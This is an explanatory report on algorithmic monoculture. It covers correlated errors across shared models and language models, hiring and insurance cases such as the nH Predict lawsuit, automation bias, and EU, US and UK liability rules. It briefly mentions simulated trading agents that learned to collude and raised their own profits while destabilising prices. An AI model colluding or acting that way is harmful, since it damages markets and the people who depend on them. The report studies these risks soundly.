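Sharing an algorithm can also lower the combined quality of its users' decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than each user's own judgement. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each employer hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on a list produced either by its own staff or by an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking.

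Suppose two hospitals each need a surgeon, and one applicant is far better than the rest. Each hospital's own panel ranks that applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the panel or algorithm ranks the applicant too low to get an offer. The table shows a hospital's chance of hiring the best applicant.

| | Other hospital uses its own panel | Other hospital uses the algorithm |
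|---|---|---|
| This hospital uses its own panel | 42% | 36% |
| This hospital uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each hospital does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Two independent panels would have an 84 per cent chance of spotting the best applicant between them, giving each hospital a 42 per cent chance of getting that applicant. When both use the algorithm, the second hospital's list repeats any mistake in the first's, so the combined chance stays at 80 per cent, or 40 per cent for each hospital.

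The effect occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy falls within a limited range. In this example, an algorithm that was right more than 84 per cent of the time would beat the two panels. If it was right less than 75 per cent of the time, a hospital whose rival used it would do better with its own panel. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of human accuracy, provided that the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. They don't show how often real algorithms fall within it. The institutions must also compete for the same people or things. Two investment funds that want the same cheap shares are competing, but two emergency departments with the same triage model don't take patients from each other.

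### Sharing data and sharing a foundation model

Institutions can share only part of a system. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing parts makes systems fail the same people. They divided the proportion of people whom every model failed by the proportion expected if the models erred independently. In the opening example, this ratio is 1 for independent errors and 10 for identical ones.

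One experiment used US census records to train models that predicted whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models for the three tasks learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same population. Across this and other datasets, sharing the sample generally raised the ratio, although the models' error rates hardly changed. The results varied from run to run because few people were failed by every model. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could have missed it.

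A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built on the same one to fail the same people more often, but their results were mixed. When the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had the most overlap in their failures. The researchers suspect that those models had all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that the foundation model's broader training had guarded against this. For both images and text, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged foundation model produced more overlap than retraining the whole model. Two hospitals whose products use the same language model therefore can't tell from that fact alone how many errors the products share.

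### How often different language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more. Accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

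Later studies found similar overlap in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

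Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information a panel of models provides. For k models with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

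A hospital that uses a model to check another model or a person should be cautious about treating their agreement as confirmation. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second check reduces errors only if it fails on different cases from the clinician. A triage model trained to copy nurses is a poor choice for this because it tends to miss the same patients they do.

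With three or more systems, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many people all of them fail. Suppose three hospitals each wrongly refuse 100 of the same 1,000 patients, and each pair has 40 refusals in common. All three hospitals refuse 40 of the same patients if every pair shares the same 40, but none if each pair shares a different 40. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and reports a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while estimates based on the pairwise correlations were about 2 per cent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

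### Hard cases and shared faults

Two models can fail together because a case is hard, even if they share no data or design. Suppose half of all patients have textbook symptoms, which neither model ever misjudges. The other half have unusual symptoms, and each model independently misjudges 20 per cent of them. Each model is then wrong about 10 per cent of all patients, and both are wrong about 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent expected by chance.

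Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong. If every model in a test has the same fault, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation grew as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the models share faults or the questions are just hard.

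A patient refused by every hospital suffers the same harm whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the hospitals share a faulty model, switching one of them to another supplier helps. If the case is hard for every model, the patient needs a different kind of evidence, such as another test or an examination by a specialist.

### Job applicants whom every system rejects

Most of what researchers know about how shared systems affect individuals comes from hiring, where people apply to many institutions in turn. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between invented job candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training raised the share of candidates rejected by all ten models from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent,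 partly because the models had become better at judging qualifications and so agreed more often. But they had also become less likely to choose older candidates, and rates of rejection by all ten ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The company pymetrics scored these applications between 2018 and 2022, based on how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10 per cent from all four. Of those who applied for ten, it recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. On average, it recommended rejecting 41.8 per cent of applications. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions and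 0.02 per cent of those who applied for ten would be rejected from all of them.

Shared software is one possible explanation, but some applicants may have suited none of the jobs. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 108 large US firms received 83,000 invented applications. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. But the invented applications were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons real employers reject the same person. pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against that person at several employers even if their models differed.

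The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant who tried a realistic range of jobs would have needed about 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### A defence of monoculture

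*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger of shared algorithms. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse. The paper's main reply to the concern that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere is that employers have a fixed number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The next employer can hire the first employer's second choice, so one rejection need not lead to rejection everywhere.

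Critics also fear that a biased shared algorithm could shut out a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan agree that this could happen if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. But they argue that even without such extreme bias, separate algorithms can leave all of a group's members without jobs, because an applicant whom every employer ranks second may never get an offer. They add that bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. They also don't think a shared algorithm must reject the same people every year, since a sensible one would consider new qualifications and recent work.

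They see arguments on both sides about how much control applicants have. Separate algorithms favor people who have the resources to send many applications, while a single algorithm makes it more tempting to game the score because everyone has the same target. Kim and colleagues found a related trade-off in a simulated job market. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get ones they preferred.

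Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, employers with separate estimates of each candidate hired better people than employers with one shared estimate of the same quality. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. They acknowledge that building one might cost too much, since somebody would still have to produce every estimate. Employers can also limit the damage by looking for information that the shared algorithm lacks.

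Hedden and Raghavan find the danger of too little experimentation the most convincing objection to many institutions using the same models. Suppose doctors always choose the treatment with the better record so far, and there is a 20 per cent chance that early bad luck makes them abandon the better of two treatments for good. If every hospital relies on one shared record, there is a 20 per cent chance that they all abandon it. If five groups of hospitals keep separate records, that chance falls to 0.03 per cent. Trading agents that give up large orders after bad luck make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this result for choices repeated over a long period, but they note that online platforms deliberately try some uncertain options.

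Their reply about exclusion works best when places are limited and each person can take only one. This is true of jobs and largely true of places in a care-management programme. Recognising a heart attack is different, because two hospitals can both recognise the same one without taking anything from another patient. Their paper leaves medicine and criminal justice to future work. Even where places are fixed, the number of people left out doesn't show whether the neediest got in. A programme using the US health score that ranked patients by cost could fill every place and still pass over sicker patients.

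### Herding in financial markets

In finance, the main worry is that similar models will buy or sell at the same time. Investors herd when they follow other people's trades instead of their own information. Suppose each investor gets a private tip about whether a share is worth buying, and each tip has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The first two investors buy, so the third can infer that both had favourable tips. Even if the third investor's tip is unfavourable, the three tips together leave a 70 per cent chance that the share is worth buying. The third investor therefore buys, and if the price stays the same, all later investors buy too, regardless of their own tips. Economists call this an information cascade. In a real market, each purchase tends to raise the price, which gives later investors less reason to follow.

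In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, and the professionals 46 to 51 per cent, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could reduce price bubbles caused by herding. But in other versions of the experiment, the models could be induced to herd when it was rational to do so, and they showed some human biases.

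This result is reassuring about imitation, but it doesn't rule out funds making the same trade because they use the same model. In this kind of experiment, each trader gets separate private information, whereas in a real market a hundred funds may give the same model the same news story. Suppose each fund has a 30 per cent chance of misreading the story as bad news. If the funds err independently, about 30 of the 100 will sell by mistake, and rarely far more than 40. If they all rely on one model's reading, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 will sell. A test for herding wouldn't detect this, because no fund copied another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also reports that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more in a crisis.

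Markets can still be volatile when institutions use different models. In simulations from *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets that mixed different language models could swing widely without any outside shock, and some agents increased their own profits while making prices more volatile. Variety can also make algorithmic collusion harder, so regulators have reason to want it even if it doesn't stabilise prices.

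In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that similar trading systems could take similar positions and make a shock worse. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies, had listed dependence on a few suppliers and more closely correlated markets among AI's main risks. In October 2025, it reported that regulators' monitoring of these risks was still at an early stage.

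### UK and EU rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks and insurers, not the technology companies that supply them. The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then require the supplier to test its resilience and report serious incidents, and can restrict the services it provides to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it.

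The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. European supervisors designate suppliers as critical based on how many major institutions depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. A lead overseer can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier doesn't comply, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist developer of language models such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

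Both sets of rules mainly address outages and cyber-attacks. Fifty banks would notice within minutes if their shared supplier's servers failed, but there might be no incident to report if its model ran normally and underrated the same borrowers at every bank. A plan to switch suppliers would keep a bank running during an outage, but the new model might underrate many of the same borrowers. A regulator would have to compare decisions across banks to find such a fault. The two laws also cover only finance, so they don't give regulators similar powers over companies that supply models to hospitals or law firms.

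### Who controls the criterion, the data and the system

A supplier with many customers has power over them even if its model makes few mistakes, because the supplier chooses the criteria for ranking people, holds the data needed to check the system, and can change or withdraw it.

The manufacturer of the US health score chose spending as the criterion for every health system that bought the product. In hiring, pymetrics and its customers shared the choice. Each employer picked at least 50 current employees as examples of success, and pymetrics designed the games and set the usual pass mark. Applicants had no say, and an employer that had mostly hired one kind of person could pass that preference on to its model.

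Whoever controls the data determines who can discover a fault. An employer that used pymetrics' software to score job applicants could see whom it had rejected, but not whether other employers had rejected the same people. Pymetrics could see this because it scored all the applications. It gave Bommasani and colleagues access to the data under an agreement that barred it from editing or vetoing their research. Averaged over all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual US test for discrimination. But when the researchers checked each job separately, about 11 per cent of the jobs with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and these jobs had received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Outsiders can't check for this when one organisation keeps the records private, as the American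 Arbitration Association does with its past awards.

The operator of the NHS App could correct a dangerous fault for every user at once, or introduce one just as quickly. A hospital that reaches a language model through its developer's servers may have to repeat its safety tests when the developer updates or retires the model. If the hospital runs a downloaded copy, nobody can change it without the hospital's consent, but the hospital has to find and install its own corrections. Control of a model can also pass to an owner the customers didn't choose, as when another company bought pymetrics in 2022 while employers were still using its models.

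A system is easier to challenge when different organisations hold these powers, as they did in Flint. If one company had kept the records, built the model that ranked homes and chosen where to dig, residents would have found it harder to show a court that a better ranking existed.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation. Staff can strike, resign or refuse an order. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work, institutions can function without this cooperation, and the public loses some of its influence over them.

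Competition is enough for the argument to hold, even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone. A company that keeps human staff where AI is cheaper loses business to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence politics, and friendlier laws then allow more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not get it back, with catastrophic results.

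One objection is that people can keep control without doing the work. Pensioners vote and receive an income from the state, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. Supporters of the argument can reply that courts, tax offices and police forces still need people to enforce those rights. If these institutions no longer needed people either, the rights might become harder to defend.

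Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn people that they were losing influence and help them resist. That would help, but it might not solve the problem of competition. The two hospitals in the hiring example both understand their situation, but each still chooses the algorithm because the hospital does better with it whatever the other does. They would need an agreement or a rule to keep their panels, and countries would find that harder to arrange.

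Human staff also don't always act in the public's interest. In Flint, the model helped a court hold the city to its promise to replace the pipes. Automation can therefore give the public more control over an institution if people can inspect the system and make the institution act on what the system reveals.

The argument is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues propose a mechanism for it but do not measure an effect. Researchers could test part of the forecast by following public agencies as they automate and checking whether those that cut the most staff become slower to correct mistakes when residents complain.

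## Who answers for a wrong ranking

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022 and needed rehabilitation in a nursing home. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of it, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth Group in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that an algorithm called nH Predict decided when to stop paying for care, while UnitedHealth says its physicians made those decisions.

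The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, largely with federal money. nH Predict comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

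The length of earlier patients' stays is a proxy label for how long they needed care. If insurers ended some of those stays too soon, a model trained on them would predict stays that are too short. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether nH Predict has this fault.

### The allegations and the reply

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the number of days the model predicted, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. They also allege that the company knew the model had a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth denies all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

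UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve cover but can't refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use its predictions to plan for a patient's return home and to help decide when to next review whether the stay is still necessary.

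Even on that account, the software could affect when cover ends. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, and nH Predict leads a coordinator to review one on day 14 and the other on day 28. A physician who decides without the software may end the first patient's cover two weeks before anyone asks whether the second still needs care. Coordinators can choose a different date, so the software's influence depends largely on how often they do and whether their managers discourage it.

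Refusals rose after UnitedHealth adopted the tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, in July 2019, so the increase alone can't show which of them caused it.

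### How few patients appeal

The plaintiffs say only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but their footnote cites 2021 figures for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives better figures. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. These figures cover requests for advance approval, not decisions to end a stay already under way, such as Lokken's.

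The 90 per cent error rate is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed refusals that are reversed. It may not hold for all refusals (the selective labels problem), because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. By KFF's figures, about 9 of every 100 refusals are reversed, 2 are upheld and 89 are never appealed. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every upheld refusal is right, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent. KFF adds that some refusals may have been reversed only because the first request lacked paperwork.

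The reversal rate also changes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers the largest insurers in 2025, reports a rate of 67 per cent for standard requests. UnitedHealth refused 17 per cent of such requests, the highest share among the six Medicare Advantage insurers examined. Finding the real error rate would require an independent review of a random sample of refusals, appealed or not.

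### Four duties

A wrong ranking can create duties to explain the decision, correct it, compensate the person it harmed and stop using the system. An organisation can meet one of these duties without meeting the others.

UnitedHealth's members receive a notice when their nursing-home cover is ending, but they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, saying they were proprietary, which the company denies. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines the tool is based on. The plaintiffs can therefore learn how staff used the predictions, but will find it much harder to work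 out why a prediction was wrong.

An independent reviewer can restore a patient's cover, but the reversal does not change the software that will assess the next patient. The plaintiffs also allege that when UnitedHealth loses an appeal, it immediately asks for new medical records so that it can start the process again. The company denies this too.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The two that survive are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Compensation therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs could win or lose regardless of whether nH Predict was accurate.

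The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums, arguing in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for a service they didn't get. UnitedHealth relies on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that amount to changing a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the magistrate judge allowed the company to add this defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

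No court has ordered UnitedHealth to stop using nH Predict, although the plaintiffs asked for such an order in their complaint. The company says coordinators have not used it to review requests for advance approval since May 2023, but they still use it for stays under way. naviHealth also served Humana, another large insurer, which faces a similar lawsuit, according to Potter. Two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software.

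The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The September ruling extended one deadline and required both sides to propose new dates for others, so a trial may come later. It would take place more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

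### When nobody, or the wrong person, seems responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can't fairly blame anyone for harm caused by some machines. We normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after its release follows rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't predict. Matthias argued that because neither controls what the machine does, neither is responsible for the harm. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

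The simulated trading agents that learned to hold back their orders come close to Matthias's description, because nobody had told them to collude. The US health score doesn't fit that description, because its manufacturer could have foreseen that ranking patients by cost would disadvantage people with poorer access to care. People can also hold an organisation responsible for choosing to release a system it can't predict.

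In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for an automated system's failure, even when the operator had little control over what happened. In her account, the operator shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but the design was too, because it relied on one person to stay alert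 through uneventful hours.

A triage nurse could end up in the same position. The nurse's name is on the chart if they accept a tool's rating and the patient deteriorates, and the hospital also has a record if they override a rating that turns out to be right. UnitedHealth likewise argues in its defence that individual physicians make the decisions. If the plaintiffs are right about the 1 per cent target, the managers who set it had more influence over how long patients stayed than the physicians who signed the refusals.

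Many lawyers reply to Matthias that courts can always hold someone responsible, because the law doesn't require anyone to have predicted the harm. Employers answer for their staff, and manufacturers answer for defective products even if they took care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

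The reply is right about most of the cases from the four sectors, but "always" goes too far. For example, parties who use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator agree that neither the association nor the human arbitrator is liable. Even where someone can be held legally responsible, the injured person has to prove the case, and the organisation being sued usually holds the evidence. For patients such as Lokken, this is a bigger obstacle than any philosophical gap in responsibility.

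### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most organisations that use these systems promise that a person checks the results. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors, largely because they trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of those ratings wrong.

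| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

Explaining a model's advice does not protect a patient if the reviewer can't recognise a fault that the explanation reveals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from models with a built-in bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone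 aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased models, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could have been chance.

Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct advice from a language model on six cases. The other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group with correct advice scored 84.9 per cent, and the group with the errors scored 73.3 per cent.

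These experiments may exaggerate the danger, since no real patient was at risk and the doctors could not examine anyone. They may also understate it, because almost a third of the suggestions in the main mammogram set were wrong, and reviewers have more reason to stop checking after hundreds of correct recommendations in a row. In one case from real use, doctors who could override the US health score did little to correct its racial bias.

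Review can also introduce errors. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors but wrongly changes a share w of its correct answers, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct answers. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases with two invented systems.

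| | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong in 5% of cases | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| System wrong in 1% of cases | 10 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The same reviewer barely helps the weaker system and makes the stronger one worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. When the AI alone was better than the person, combining them tended to reduce accuracy.

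An organisation can still make review more useful by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, although this takes longer. Managers can also plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Without such a count, a hospital or insurer that says a person checks every decision has no evidence that the checks work.

### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

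The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include emergency patient triage systems, systems that prioritise emergency calls, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. They also include systems that help a court interpret facts and law, or do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. An arbitration tool like the American Arbitration Association's would probably qualify if parties used it in the EU.

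The list does not include trading agents or software that a law firm uses to review documents for a client. A model that ranks streets for pipe replacement may not count as a safety component, since it doesn't directly control or protect the water supply. The entry on health insurance applies to risk assessment and pricing but not to decisions to end coverage. A tool like nH Predict might still fall under a separate entry for public benefits and services, including healthcare, if the insurer was acting on behalf of a public authority.

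A provider can also avoid high-risk status by showing that a listed system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict in roughly those terms. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so it would exclude most tools that score patients.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus has postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for uses on the list is 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities face a separate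 deadline. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Organisations need that legal basis to compare a system's errors across groups.

Once the duties apply, a provider must check its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A deployer must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and suspend any system it has reason to think is dangerous. The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the Pakistani doctors' results suggest that awareness is not enough. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, except where the system manages critical infrastructure.

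Until then, Europeans can rely on data protection law, which generally bars fully automated decisions that have serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An insurer in the EU therefore could not avoid the rule just by having a physician sign each refusal. In 2025 the same court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to them. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

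### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The manufacturer stays liable for faults in later updates that it controls.

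A patient who suffers a heart attack because triage software rated chest pain too low could use these rules against the software's maker. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a family like Lokken's, which lost money, could not sue on that ground alone. The same limit excludes investors who lose money through a trading agent and litigants who never receive a crucial email. Companies cannot claim under the directive either, so a business could not recover the cost of a cloud outage. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue careless users of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

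### The four sectors compared

Neither the US nor the UK has a general law on liability for AI. The table shows which rules matter most in each sector as of December 2026.

| Use | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | High-risk duties from December 2027; product liability for injury | Malpractice law; civil rights rule on patient care tools | Negligence law; medical device rules for some tools |
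| Document review by law firms | Not on the high-risk list; professional rules | Lawyer must certify a reasonable inquiry | Duties to the court; professional regulators |
| Arbitration | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Narrow grounds to cancel an award; broad immunity for arbitrators | Challenge for serious irregularity; immunity unless the arbitrator acts in bad faith |
| Trading | Not on the high-risk list; financial rules require tests and controls | Market access rule | Financial rules; named senior managers answer for their areas |
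| Power, water and cloud services | High-risk duties from December 2027 for safety components only | Reliability and safety rules for each industry; contracts | Rules for each industry; contracts |

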